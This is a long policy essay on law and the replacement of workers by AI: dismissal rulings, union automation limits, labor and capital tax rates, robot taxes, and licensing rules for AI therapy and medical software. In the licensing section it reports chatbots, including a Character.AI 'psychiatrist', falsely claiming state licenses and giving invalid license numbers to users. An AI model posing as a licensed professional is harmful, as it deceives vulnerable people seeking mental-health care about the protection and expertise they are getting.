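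In 2024 a Beijing company moved all its manual map-data collection to AI, abolished the department that did it and dismissed a man who had done the work since 2009. The company argued that the change was an outside event that justified the dismissal, but the arbitrators and two courts ruled for him, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). They reasoned that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could have foreseen the change, so it was not an outside event and the company could not shift the risk onto its employee. The company also failed to show that it had tried to agree on new terms with him.

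In the best-known case, a company in Hangzhou paid a man named Zhou 300,000 yuan ($43,900) a year to check the accuracy of AI models' answers. When AI took over the checking, the company offered him a lower position with a 40% pay cut, and dismissed him when he refused. Pak (2026) reported in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that an appeal court upheld a ruling that the dismissal was unlawful. The company was neither downsizing nor in difficulty, and the court found the pay cut unreasonable. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court issued judgment determining that companies cannot terminate employees*, the court ruled on April 28, 2026, and released the ruling in a set of typical cases, which Chinese courts publish as guidance.

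These decisions do not ban replacement by AI, although headlines such as Swezey's *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (2026) may suggest otherwise. Taylor Wessing points out that an employer can still end a contract by agreement, and that Article 41 allows redundancies after major technological innovation. A third ruling, from Guangzhou, also leaves open the possibility of lawful replacement. A company dismissed a graphic designer named Wei, claiming that AI could do the job, while it was creating a new kind of design job. Chen Shiyuan, the appeal judge, said that AI could in principle count as a major change, according to 央广网's *公司以“AI替岗”裁员，法官详解为何解雇违法* (2026), a Chinese state radio report. The technology must have made replacement in that particular job irresistible, unforeseeable and beyond the employer's control. The job must also have disappeared for good,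 with no reasonable way to keep the person on through training or a transfer. As AI improves, Chen's test becomes easier for employers to meet, except for the foreseeability requirement, which becomes harder.

An employer that loses such a case has to pay, but not always very much. Wei's employer had already paid about 33,000 yuan in severance and 8,000 in place of a month's notice, and the courts added about 35,000, or roughly four months' pay. The sum was much larger for the man in Beijing, who had worked there for fifteen years. Chinese severance is about one month's pay per year of service, and the amount doubles if the dismissal is unlawful.

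In a similar case in Spain in 2019, a labor court in Las Palmas ruled that a company had unfairly dismissed an office worker after giving her tasks to a software robot. The court held that automating to cut costs was not a sufficient reason. Spanish law does list technical change among the fair grounds for dismissal, so its courts start from a different text than Chinese courts do, and Fierro Rodríguez (2026) argues in *Una sentencia china no exportable sobre despido e inteligencia artificial* that the Hangzhou ruling cannot be exported. In Spain, an unfair dismissal costs the employer 33 days' pay per year of service, against 20 for a fair one. For someone with ten years in the job, the difference is 130 days' pay. The employer can usually choose to pay the compensation for unfair dismissal instead of taking the worker back.

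Dismissal rules like this protect workers best while AI is only slightly cheaper than they are. If an unlawful dismissal costs six months' pay and the software costs a tenth of the salary, the company recovers the money in under seven months, and few companies would be deterred by that. If the software costs nine tenths of the salary, recovery takes five years, and most would wait.

The same payment discourages hiring. If an employer sees a one-in-three chance that AI will take over a new job within three years, the expected payment is two months' salary. Spread over the three years, that adds almost 6% to the cost of the employee, close to what the required contributions add in the American example. A company can let a software contract expire without paying anything. Economists have generally found that dismissal rules reduce both firing and hiring, but they agree less about the effect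 on total employment. When employers expect AI to keep improving, more new jobs look temporary, so the effect on hiring is probably stronger than it was in the past. That effect falls mostly on young people and others who don't yet have a job.

### How dockworkers won a limit on machines

A union can bargain for a limit on automation that no labor statute contains. The International Longshoremen's Association, which represents dockworkers on the US East and Gulf coasts, has a contract that forbids fully automated terminals and equipment, meaning machinery that runs without human interaction. Employers may bring in semi-automated equipment only after the two sides agree on staffing. The union went on strike for three days in October 2024, partly over automation, and the contract its members ratified in February 2025 keeps the ban until September 2030.

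This clause applies because the employer wants to use a machine, so it still holds where the duties in labor statutes end, as long as the contract lasts and the union can enforce it.

West Coast dockworkers sold the same right. In 1960 their union let employers mechanize largely as they chose, in return for about $5 million a year paid into a fund for early retirement and guaranteed earnings. In its 2008 contract the union also accepted automated terminals, and Los Angeles and Long Beach now have several. This approach lets productivity rise and shares some of the gain with displaced workers, while the East Coast approach keeps more of the jobs at shippers' expense. Neither does much for people who would have become dockworkers ten years later, unless the staffing terms also cover new hires.

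Both unions had unusual power, because a port can't move and a strike there stops trade within hours. Call centers have been moving abroad for decades, and only about 6% of American private-sector workers belong to a union. A ban on AI agents in one company's contract would mostly help its competitors, so a limit in customer service would probably need to cover a whole industry.

### The case for lighter labor rules

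If labor law makes people more expensive than software, one response is to reduce it. Frazier (2026), an AI and law fellow at the University of Texas, made a version of this argument in testimony to a US House committee. Frazier expects work to become shorter-term and more independent, with many people working for several firms at once in a "Portfolio Economy." Workers' security would come from their skills and range of clients, and laws written for a long career with one employer would get in the way. Frazier also argues that nobody can predict which jobs AI will change, so detailed rules written around today's AI would soon be obsolete. Most firms with fewer than twenty employees expect AI to make them hire more people, Frazier notes, which suggests that flexibility could lead to more jobs. But this evidence comes from a survey of expectations, and the firms may be wrong.

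Sanders's staff want a 32-hour week with no loss of pay, at least 12 weeks of guaranteed paid family and medical leave, and a tax on automation. Their report relies on a forecast that AI could replace 83% of customer-service representatives within ten years, a number they got by asking ChatGPT to go through job descriptions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects a 5% decline in the same jobs from 2025 to 2035. The Bureau's figure looks low given how fast AI is improving, but the staff's figure is hardly evidence. Their shorter week would also widen the cost gap between employees and software. Paying 40 hours' wages for 32 hours of work would raise the office employee's hourly wage from $25.00 to $31.25, an increase more than twice the total contributions the law now requires.

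Frazier's argument is stronger on flexibility than on cost. A rule that makes a new hire hard to dismiss can discourage hiring, as the Chinese and Spanish cases suggest, but the United States has few such rules left to relax. The main distinction left in its labor law is between employees and contractors. Making the office worker a contractor could save a company up to $11.41 an hour in benefits. A contractor who bought the same insurance, time off and pension would have to charge about $36 an hour to be equally well off, so the company would save money only if the worker ended up with less. Even at $25 an hour with no benefits, the person would cost ten times as much as Amazon's software.

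## Taxes on wages compared with taxes on software

The $2.56 an hour that US law adds to the cost of an office employee doesn't include the taxes taken out of the employee's pay. Those taxes can also make hiring more expensive, because people decide whether to take a job partly by its take-home pay. The *effective tax rate* includes both kinds of tax. It is the share of the cost of labor or capital that goes to tax, after counting every tax, deduction and allowance.

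In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (2020), Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo put the US tax rate at 25.5% on labor and about 5% on software and equipment. Much of the later debate starts from these two numbers, which are easy to misread.

### The tax in a wage

The tax rate on labor measures the gap between what a firm pays for an employee and what the employee gets. The largest part is payroll tax, 15.3% of salary, split between employer and employee. Income tax adds about 10%, the average for people below the top 5% of earners. The rest comes from benefits. Workers value a dollar of employer-paid insurance or pension at about 65 cents, so the economists count the other 35 cents as if it were tax.

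Suppose an employee costs $100, with $90 in salary and $10 in benefits. Taxes take $22.77 of the salary, and $3.50 of the benefits is worth nothing to the employee, so the combined rate is about 26%. The paper's rate, based on national accounts, is slightly lower at 25.5%. At 25.5%, a firm must spend about $134 for the employee to end up with $100.

The paper also reports a rate of 33.5%, which includes the public benefits that people lose when they find work. That rate would raise the $134 to about $150.

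Some of this isn't a tax in the ordinary sense, because the government never receives the 35 cents. Workers also get something in return for payroll taxes. As the law professor Daniel Hemel points out in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?*, people who pay more into Social Security get a larger pension, up to a point. For a worker who values that pension, the true rate is below 25.5%.

### The tax in a machine

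For capital, the rate compares what a machine earns for the firm after depreciation with what the investors who paid for it keep after all taxes. At a 5% rate, a machine has to earn about $105 for investors to keep $100.

The rate is low mainly because of how firms deduct the cost of machines. The traditional method spreads the deduction over the years a machine takes to wear out. With *immediate write-off*, also called full expensing or 100% bonus depreciation, a firm deducts the whole cost in the first year.

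Deducting the full cost of software immediately gives a corporation the same rate of return on it as if there were no corporate tax. If a corporation paying 21% tax buys software for $1,000, the write-off cuts its tax bill by $210, so it has put in only $790 of its own money. The government later takes 21% of what the software earns. The corporation therefore gets 79% of the earnings for 79% of the cost, so a purchase that would be barely worth making without the tax is still worth making.

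The remaining tax is the one investors pay personally, which depends on who they are. With full write-off, under the paper's formulas, a corporation that raises money from shareholders faces only the shareholders' own rate, historically about 15%. A partnership that invests its owners' money faces a rate of zero. A corporation that borrows can also deduct the interest, which may push its rate below zero, meaning the tax system subsidizes the purchase. The 5% is an average over such cases.

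The $105 is the cost of $100 of return, not of $100 of machinery. Most of the yearly cost of software is its loss of value, which firms can deduct in full. Say software loses a quarter of its value each year, close to the paper's estimate, and investors want 4% after tax. Using $100 of software for a year costs $29 with no tax and $29.21 with a 5% tax on the return. So software use that would cost a firm $100 without the tax costs about $100.70 with it, compared with $134 for $100 of take-home pay.

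That makes the difference between labor and software larger than it first appears, but it also means that taxes on capital do little to narrow the difference. At the 20% rate that applied in 2000, the same software would have cost only about $103.

### Which years the figures describe

The effective tax rate on software and equipment was about 20% in 2000, about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. More generous write-offs explain about half of the drop between 2000 and the 2010s. The rate on labor stayed near 25.5%. The economists' main comparison of actual and ideal taxes uses the 2010s system, so it starts from 10%, not the better-known 5%.

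The full write-off applied through 2022 and then began to shrink. In 2025 Congress permanently restored it to 100%, according to the MIT Stone Center's *How the US tax code incentivizes companies to replace workers with AI* (2026). The Center gives 25.5% and 5% as today's rates, which it takes from the 2020 paper, but 5% is a fair estimate now that the full write-off is back. Because the write-off no longer expires, firms have less reason to rush purchases, and a company can count on it when planning to automate over ten years.

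### What better rates would do

Acemoglu and colleagues calculate the rates that would raise the same revenue at the least cost to people's welfare. The principle is to tax something less if people supply much less of it when the government taxes it. For capital, the best rate *t* satisfies

*t* / (1 − *t*) = *m* / *e*

where *e* is the percentage by which supply grows when the after-tax reward rises by 1%, and *m* reflects how badly the government needs the money. For labor, the economists use the same formula and then subtract a correction, because wages set by bargaining and other frictions already keep employment too low. They measure these frictions by the lasting loss of earnings when people lose a job, which most studies put between 5% and 25%, and they use 15%.

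With a supply elasticity of 0.65 for capital and 0.7 for labor, the best tax rates in the model are 26.65% on capital and 18.22% on labor. Replacing the 2010s tax rates with these raises employment by 4.02% and workers' share of national income by 0.78 percentage points, and cuts the range of automated tasks by 4.1%. The welfare gain is small, at 0.38% of consumption, partly because people who work more have less free time.

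If Congress won't change those rates, the next best policy in the model is an automation tax of 10.15%. It applies only to machines that do tasks in which people still have an advantage, so firms automate a task only when doing so cuts its cost by more than 10.15%. Employment rises by 1.14% while net output falls by 0.10%, because the tax stops only what the economists call "so-so" automation, which replaces people without saving much. The tax would not protect the customer-service job described earlier, where the software costs $2.41 an hour and the employee $36.42.

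The paper also estimates how much each added job costs the government. All the reforms below start from the tax system of 2000, and the last three reduce revenue by as much as the cuts that Congress made by the mid-2010s.

| Reform | Rate on capital | Rate on labor | Added employment | Cost per added job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual cuts by the mid-2010s | 10% | 25.5% | 1.01% | $162,851 |
| Actual cuts including 2017 | 5% | 25.5% | 1.47% | $169,857 |
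| Cut labor taxes only | 20% | 21.09% | 3.56% | $45,954 |
| Cut capital taxes, add an 11.42% automation tax | 8.58% | 25.5% | 2.43% | $67,316 |
| Cut labor taxes, raise capital taxes | 26.65% | 18.22% | 5.06% | $32,378 |

In the model, cutting capital taxes is an expensive way to create jobs because some of the new investment goes into machines that replace people. These results are simulated. Studies of what firms did after real write-offs are better evidence on the first two rows.

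### How much depends on one number

The published comments on the paper focus on *e* for capital. Eric Zwick noted that an earlier study of write-offs had found values between 6 and 14, roughly ten or more times 0.65. Robert Hall thought that a value below one was extremely low, and that the best capital rate might be around 10%, the US rate in the 2010s before the 2017 reform. Setting *e* to 6 in the formula and holding everything else fixed gives a best rate of about 4%, which would make the US rate of 10% too high.

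Acemoglu replied that investment by individual firms may respond strongly to taxes, but that total household saving responds much less, and that the best studies put that response at about 0.7. Restrepo added that the gains in employment and welfare remain at higher values. The paper shows that the tax system is still biased against labor if *e* is 1, but 1 is far below 6.

The estimate for labor also depends on the correction for frictions. Without it, the formula gives a best labor rate of about 25%, almost exactly the actual rate. The United States clearly taxes wages more heavily than software, but economists still dispute the numbers that determine whether it taxes wages too heavily.

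The model also treats capital as losing 5.5% of its value a year, which suits a mixture of buildings and machines. Software loses value about four times as fast, so a tax on its return adds proportionally less to its cost. Even the recommended 26.65% tax would make software only about 5% more expensive. Most of any shift from software to workers would therefore have to come from lower taxes on labor.

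Lawrence Katz doubted that officials could tell so-so automation from the valuable kind. He gave the example of driverless trucks, which may seem to replace drivers for a modest saving but could cut the cost of long-distance transport enough to create new markets and more short-haul jobs. Zwick expected firms to relabel their purchases to avoid an automation tax, as they already do to get faster write-offs, and predicted that the tax would create work for accountants. Acemoglu agreed that the practicality of such a tax needed more thought, and said that reducing the subsidy to capital and cutting payroll taxes would help even without it.

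The Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the argument ignores the useful work that people such as supermarket cashiers can do once machines take over the checkout. The model does let them move to other tasks, but it mostly leaves out the new kinds of work that automation may create, so the objection has some merit.

### Does the tax code favor robots?

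Hemel rejects the claim that the tax system favors software over workers, and the disagreement is partly about what "favor" means. If Lisa earns $10, pays 40% tax and saves the remaining $6 for a year at 10% interest, she earns 60 cents of interest. A pure income tax also takes 40% of that interest, which leaves her $6.36. A consumption tax, which taxes money only when people spend it, leaves her $6.60, as if her interest were tax-free. If the government instead taxes wages at 40% and interest at 20%, she has $6.48, which is between the two. The US system also lies between an income tax and a consumption tax, so a 5% rate on software is too low by the income tax standard and too high by the consumption tax standard.

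This is a good reply to anyone who infers a bias just from comparing 25.5% with 5%. It is weaker against Acemoglu and colleagues, who calculate the best rates from how people respond instead of starting from an income tax. But the same disagreement affects their formula, because if savers responded without limit to the after-tax return, the best tax on capital would be zero, as under a consumption tax.

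Hemel's reply on write-offs does more damage to the usual argument. Abbott and Bogenschneider compared a $100,000 robot that lasts seven years with a worker who earns $100,000 over the same period. They argued that the robot has a tax advantage because the firm can deduct most of its cost early. Hemel pointed out that the two don't cost the same, because money paid later is worth less. At 10% interest, seven yearly payments of $14,286 are worth $69,549 today, so the worker should be compared with a robot at that price. At a 21% tax rate, writing off that robot immediately saves the firm $14,605. Deducting the wages saves $3,000 a year for seven years, which is also worth $14,605 today.

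Writing off a machine's cost immediately treats the machine the way the tax code already treats wages, and a slower schedule would put the machine at a disadvantage. The remaining difference is between the taxes workers pay on their wages and the taxes investors pay on their returns.

Taxes on wages give a firm a reason to automate only if the firm bears part of them. Hemel cites the standard view among economists that employees bear the whole payroll tax through lower pay. If so, abolishing it would raise take-home pay and leave the firm's costs unchanged. In the model of Acemoglu and colleagues, people work less when the government taxes them more, so firms bear part of the tax. The standard view probably fits least well at the bottom of the pay scale. An employer can't cut a wage that is already at the legal minimum, so at $7.25 an hour the employer's share of payroll tax adds 55 cents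 to the cost of each hour worked.

Hemel also argues that automation replaces some taxed workers with others, because the people who make the machines pay tax on their wages too. A bar that replaces its bartenders with robots is mostly paying engineers somewhere else, and the federal tax on an engineer's next dollar of earnings can reach 40.22%, a higher rate than a bartender pays.

In the customer-service example, if the whole $2.41 for an hour of software went to highly paid engineers, they would pay at most 97 cents of tax on it. An hour of the employee's work brings in about $8.20 in tax, leaving out the discount on benefits. The engineers' labor is taxed at a higher rate than the employee's, but an hour of software uses far too little of it to make up the difference, because the same software can serve thousands of customers at once.

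But the company also saves $34.01 an hour. If all of that becomes taxable profit, it yields $7.14 in tax at the 21% corporate rate, and the government loses almost nothing. At 17.5%, the average rate corporations actually paid in 2018, it yields $5.95, and the government loses about $1.30 an hour. Abbott and Bogenschneider warned that automation could cost governments hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars a year. They multiplied $2.7 trillion in wages for work that machines could already do by workers' tax rates of 25% to 55%, which assumes that nobody pays tax on the savings and that none of the displaced workers earns a taxable wage again.

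### AI rented by the month or the minute

Companies often rent AI instead of buying it, as with customer-service software that charges by the minute or by the solved problem. A company deducts these fees as it pays them, much as it deducts wages, so it doesn't benefit directly from immediate write-off. The AI supplier benefits because it buys the servers, and it may pass some of the saving on to its customers.

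The saving from equipment write-offs is small. Suppose half of a $100 subscription pays for equipment that loses a quarter of its value each year. Cutting the effective tax rate on that equipment from 20% to 5% lets the supplier lower its price by about $1.30, and write-offs account for only part of that $1.30. A supplier with no profits gets even less at first, since it has no tax bill to reduce.

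For rented AI, most of the tax difference comes from the taxes on the employee. If the government abolished all of them and the office employee accepted the same take-home pay and benefits, an hour of work would cost the firm about $28.20 instead of $36.42. This is the largest effect the taxes could have, because it assumes that the firm bears all of them. The employee would still cost far more than software at $2.41.

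A firm that buys AI outright may get worse tax treatment than one that rents it. The buyer usually can't immediately deduct the cost of patents and copyrights acquired from another company, and must spread the deduction over 15 years.

### Robot taxes and neutral taxes

Abbott and Bogenschneider wanted the tax system to be at least neutral between people and machines. They suggested some mix of five changes: denying deductions for automated workers, an automation tax modeled on unemployment insurance, tax preferences for human workers, a self-employment tax on corporations, and a higher corporate tax rate.

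If a firm can deduct a machine's full cost immediately, a higher corporate tax rate would hardly discourage automation. The government would pay a larger share of the machine's cost and take an equally larger share of its earnings. If the firm borrowed to buy the machine, a higher rate would increase the subsidy, because the interest deduction would be worth more.

At a 21% tax rate, $1 of nondeductible spending costs a firm as much after tax as $1.27 of deductible spending. If firms couldn't deduct spending on machines, a machine would therefore have to be about 21% cheaper than a worker to match the worker's after-tax cost. Denying the deduction would roughly offset the taxes on labor if firms bear those taxes in full, but it would be much too harsh if workers bear them.

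The proposed automation tax would fall on employers whose layoffs the Treasury Department attributed to automation. Hemel objects that it would hit a bar that replaces a bartender with a machine, but not a new bar next door that never hired a bartender. The tax could speed up the decline of businesses that still employ people. Tax preferences for human workers most resemble the labor tax cuts that look cheapest per job in the simulations, though a hiring credit needs careful design.

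Some policies called robot taxes only reduce a subsidy. In 2017 South Korea announced what newspapers called the world's first robot tax, but the plan was to cut an existing deduction for investment in automation. Companies could deduct 3% to 7% of their investment from their taxes, depending on their size, and the reform would lower that rate by up to two percentage points. Earlier that year the European Parliament had rejected a tax on robot owners to support displaced workers, because of concerns that it would stifle innovation.

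In October 2025, the Senate HELP Committee Minority Staff proposed a robot tax on large corporations, with the money going to workers harmed by AI. The staff contrasted it with the tax breaks in that year's budget law, which they said would expand automation. Their proposal sets no rate and doesn't define a robot. A tax on profits would raise money without changing which jobs companies automate, while a charge on each machine or automated task would affect those decisions but require counting the tasks.

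### A case for taxing each automated task

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) argues for taxing automation by the task, even if the tax system does not favor software over wages. Laid-off workers spend less, so every firm that sells to them loses some revenue. The firm that automates keeps all the savings but bears only its own share of the lost sales.

In the model, *N* identical firms each decide what fraction of their jobs to automate. Suppose a worker costs $100 and AI costs $30, so each automated job saves $70. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, leaving them $70 short, and workers spend half their income on these firms' products. Each lost job therefore removes $35 of sales. With ten firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of that. In this example, the cost of automating one more job rises by $1 with each percentage point of the workforce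 already replaced, because the remaining jobs are less suitable for automation.

Each firm therefore automates 66.5% of its jobs, the point at which converting the next job would cost $66.50. If the ten firms could agree to maximize their total profit, they would stop at 35%, and workers would lose fewer jobs. Automation would then raise profit by $6.13 per original job, compared with $1.16 when each firm acts alone. But the agreement would not hold, because each firm earns more by automating further whatever the others do.

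A tax equal to the sales that other firms lose, $31.50 per automated job, makes each firm stop after automating 35% of its jobs. A tax on profits doesn't change how much a firm automates, because the choice that maximizes profit also maximizes 80% of profit. A universal basic income adds the same amount to sales however much a firm automates, so it doesn't change the firm's best choice either. Giving workers shares in the company helps very little. The Senate staff also want large corporations to give workers at least 20% of their stock. If that gives workers 20% of profits, each firm in this example would automate 66.2% of its jobs instead of 66.5%.

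Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that only an automation tax fully corrects the problem. This follows from their model, but the size of the tax depends heavily on how much of their income displaced workers recover. The example's 30% recovery rate is only illustrative. In the studies of job loss that Acemoglu and colleagues used, workers lost 5% to 25% of their earnings in the long run, so they recovered roughly 75% to 95%. At 85%, the tax in the example falls from $31.50 to $6.75. Those studies don't cover the first months without work, and AI could make recovery much harder if it takes over many occupations at once. But if displaced workers found better-paid jobs, firms would automate too little, and the right policy in the model would be a subsidy.

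Other assumptions also make the problem look larger. In the basic version, owners spend none of their extra profit on the firms' products, and the economists accept that the effect shrinks when they do. The effect also depends on the workers being important customers of the firms that replace them. This may be true of the whole economy, but a call center's former employees buy very little from its clients. The model also leaves out the interest rate or tax cuts that a central bank or government can make when spending is weak across the economy.

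The tax would require the government to know how many tasks each firm has automated. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest that tax authorities could estimate this from payroll records and AI purchases. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that AI is harder to tax than physical machines because it is intangible, moves easily between countries and is part of many different services. A law firm may use one AI subscription both to check a paralegal's work and to avoid hiring a second paralegal, and the invoice will be the same for either use.

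## Licensed professions and jobs reserved for people

Labor law and taxes make a person more expensive to hire, but licensing rules can bar a person from doing the job. An *occupational license* is the government permission a person needs before practicing a trade or profession. About one in four US jobs requires one, according to Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), an interview with the law professor Rebecca Haw Allensworth. Licensing exists mainly to protect clients, who still need that protection when software does the work.

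### Titles and practice

Licensing laws usually combine a title rule, which controls who may call themselves a doctor or a nurse, with a practice rule, which controls who may do the work. An unlicensed person who treats patients breaks the practice rule, even if they admit they have no license, while one who prints "MD" on a business card but treats nobody breaks only the title rule.

A chatbot can comply with a title rule simply by never claiming the title. It is harder to predict whether a practice rule covers a chatbot, because that depends on how the statute describes the work and whom it forbids to do it. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act makes it unlawful for "any person" to practice medicine without a license. Software isn't a person, but the company that runs it usually counts as one in law. If a court accepts that a company practices medicine through its chatbot, the statute would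 restrict software more than the words "any person" suggest.

Pennsylvania sued Character Technologies on that theory in May 2026. The company runs Character.AI, where more than 20 million people a month chat with AI characters that users design. In its *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026), the Pennsylvania Department of State says an investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose Emilie, a character listed as a doctor of psychiatry. He told it that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression and offered to book an assessment, then claimed to hold a Pennsylvania license and gave an invalid license number. By mid-April, users had exchanged about 45,500 messages with Emilie. The state asked the court for a preliminary injunction to stop the company's characters from posing as licensed professionals.

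The state relies on the practice rule, but its strongest facts are about the title. Data Privacy and Security Insider (2026) describes the broader issue as whether role-play can become conduct that the state regulates as medicine. If the state wins only on Emilie's false claims, the company can remove them and let the character keep discussing depression and medication.

Other companies have the same problem. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five companion and role-playing sites, including Replika and Talkie, gave a reporter false Pennsylvania license numbers. Where a site had no ready-made doctor, the reporter created one by writing a description. It is hard to say that a site deceives a user who creates a pretend doctor, but the case is much stronger when a user searches for psychiatry and finds Emilie.

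### What a license costs its holder

To practice independently in California, a therapist needs a master's degree, 3,000 hours of supervised work and passing scores on state exams. The fees are a small burden compared with the training. Once licensed, the therapist must pay for continuing education and malpractice insurance, keep records, keep clients' information confidential and answer to a board that can revoke the license.

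A general chatbot can give similar help without meeting these requirements, because several laws depend on what a company claims its product is for. Federal law treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. In 2016, Congress excluded software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to diagnosis or treatment. So an app that promises to "ease everyday stress" can fall outside device law while one that promises to treat an anxiety disorder falls inside it, even if both give the same user the same responses.

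Self-help writers don't need a license either, and for good reason. But a chatbot, unlike a book, can respond to what a particular reader says about a failing marriage or a wish to die, so the comparison with a book gets weaker as the software improves.

### Therapy through the five questions

The five questions used for the truck rules also work well for therapy. A therapist's duties apply mostly because the therapist is licensed. They protect clients, who often can't judge the quality of the help they get and may be in danger, and sometimes other people whom a client threatens.

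Nearly all the harms remain when software replaces the therapist. It can give bad advice, miss a crisis or keep a record that someone else reads later. It removes the danger of a drunk or exhausted therapist, but adds the danger that a fault in one model reaches all its users at once.

Other law covers some of this. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that breaks its own privacy promises. In 2023, it made the online therapy company BetterHelp pay $7.8 million for sharing users' data with advertisers. Injured users can also sue. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let a mother's lawsuit against Character Technologies over her 14-year-old son's suicide go ahead, treating the app as a product for some of her claims. Twelve laws in eleven states require "companion" chatbots to refer suicidal users to crisis services and to disclose that they are AI, according to *State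 laws on AI therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a survey by an app maker.

For a client in Illinois, the comparison looks roughly like this:

| Duty | Licensed therapist | General chatbot offered as self-help |
|---|---|---|
| Before starting | Degree, supervised practice, exam, license | None |
| Confidentiality | State mental health confidentiality law | The company's own privacy policy, and consumer law |
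| Threats and abuse | Must act on a serious threat to an identifiable person and report suspected child abuse | No equivalent professional duty |
| Discipline | The state can suspend or revoke the license | No license to lose |
| Harmful advice | Malpractice, judged against a competent therapist | Product liability or negligence, with little case law so far |

Clients are most likely to misjudge their position on confidentiality. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court ruled that federal courts can't force a licensed therapist, in that case a social worker, to reveal what a client said in treatment. Chatbot users have no such privilege. In a copyright case brought by news publishers, a New York court ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed.

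The cost of the license matters less than these differences in protection. In an invented example, a therapist spends $140,000 in tuition and lost pay to qualify, then gives 1,000 sessions a year for 30 years and pays $2,000 a year for insurance, fees and courses. At 5% interest, qualifying and staying licensed costs about $11 a session. If a session costs $150, weekly therapy comes to $650 a month, and would still come to about $600 without any of those costs. Licensing also raises prices by keeping people out of the profession. The Obama White House reviewed the research in 2015 and found price increases of 3% to 16%. Undoing a 16% increase would bring the monthly bill down to $560, compared with $9.99 for Character.AI's premium plan.

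Licensing matters more for people who would work for less. A sensible neighbor with two weeks of training might listen to someone's troubles for $25 an hour, but can't lawfully sell this as therapy. Software marketed as self-help can serve the same customers for $10 a month. The neighbor can also avoid the rule by calling the service coaching, so the legal difference is smaller than it first appears, but the neighbor can see perhaps thirty clients a week, while software can serve far more.

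### The Illinois law and the states that followed

In August 2025, Illinois enacted the best-known law on AI therapy, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. Nobody may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public, including through internet-based AI, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and notes, but need the client's written consent if the software works from a recorded or transcribed session. They may not let AI make therapeutic decisions, talk with clients therapeutically, or "detect emotions or mental states". AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves the plan. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation can fine violators up to $10,000 per violation after a hearing.

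The act defines therapy broadly, as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, which would cover many conversations with a general chatbot. But it exempts self-help materials that are available to the public and "do not purport to offer therapy". Whether a chatbot counts as self-help material is debatable. If it does, the seemingly strict practice rule works almost like a title rule for software, and a company can avoid it by not claiming to offer therapy.

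The limits on therapists are firmer. A therapist may not use software, even software she has chosen and tested, to talk clients through a bad night between sessions or flag signs of despair in a transcript. For these uses, the law restricts her more than it restricts general products like ChatGPT, which her clients may ask to do both.

The Illinois act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians, so on a literal reading a psychiatrist who offers psychotherapy in the state violates the act, though nobody can have intended that. The act's limits on using AI don't mention physicians either, which leaves psychiatrists freer than psychologists to use AI.

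Other states chose different triggers. Moen lists these penalties and enforcers:

| State | What the law restricts | Maximum fine per violation | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Therapy that no licensed person conducts, and therapists' own use of AI | $10,000 | Department of Financial and Professional Regulation |
| Nevada | AI presented as a therapist or doctor, or programmed to give professional mental health care | $15,000 | Division of Public and Behavioral Health |
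| Utah | Selling what users type, or targeting ads with it; chatbots must disclose that they are AI | $2,500 | Division of Consumer Protection |
| Tennessee | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | $5,000 | Consumer protection law, which also lets users sue |

Nevada's wording deals most directly with duties tied to a person. The law applies to AI systems whose work would count as professional mental health care if a human did it, even when no human therapist is involved. However, it covers only systems "specifically programmed" for that purpose, which probably leaves out a general chatbot that gives the same help. Nevada also bars schools from using AI as a counselor, psychologist or social worker.

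Rhode Island and Vermont passed laws on the Illinois model in June 2026. In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 903, according to *California Vetoed Its AI Therapy Bill (SB 903)* (The Professions Cloud, 2026). The bill would have banned advertising chatbots as therapy and added rules for using AI in formal health care, according to *As AI 'therapists' dish out advice* (Ibarra, 2026). By November, *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) also listed Colorado and Maine. Its total of seven states includes Tennessee, though a chatbot there may do anything a therapist does as long as nobody advertises it as a therapist.

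Free-speech law may limit how far states can go. In March 2026, the Supreme Court decided *Chiles v. Salazar*, which concerned a Colorado ban on "conversion therapy", which aims to change a young person's sexual orientation or gender identity. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) explains that the Court held that a law regulating talk therapy according to the counselor's viewpoint must pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Raises Challenges for State Regulation* (2026) reports that the 8–1 decision raises questions about licensing boards' power over harmful speech by professionals.

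A rule about who may offer therapy, regardless of what they say, looks safer. The federal appeals court for New Jersey upheld that state's license requirement for out-of-state doctors who see patients by video without applying strict scrutiny, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Says History Backs NJ Telehealth License Rule*. The Illinois act resembles that requirement more than it resembles Colorado's ban. A state that listed the opinions a chatbot may not express to a depressed user would have more trouble defending its law if courts treat a chatbot's output as speech. The Florida judge in the Character Technologies case declined, at an early stage, to hold that chatbot output is speech.

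### Medicine

When an AI product does claim to diagnose, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does some of the job of a licensing board, but it evaluates the product instead of the practitioner. In 2018, it authorized the first system that detects a diabetic eye disease without a specialist reading the image, after the maker tested it on 900 patients. A doctor qualifies once and may then treat almost anything, while the FDA authorizes each device for a stated use.

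FDA authorization doesn't determine whether software may make decisions that state law reserves for doctors. In January 2026, Utah began a trial in which software from the startup Doctronic renews prescriptions for some long-term conditions. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drug, after which the software can renew prescriptions alone. The trial excludes controlled drugs. Doctronic said it had bought malpractice insurance for the system, so in this case using software doesn't avoid that cost of licensed practice.

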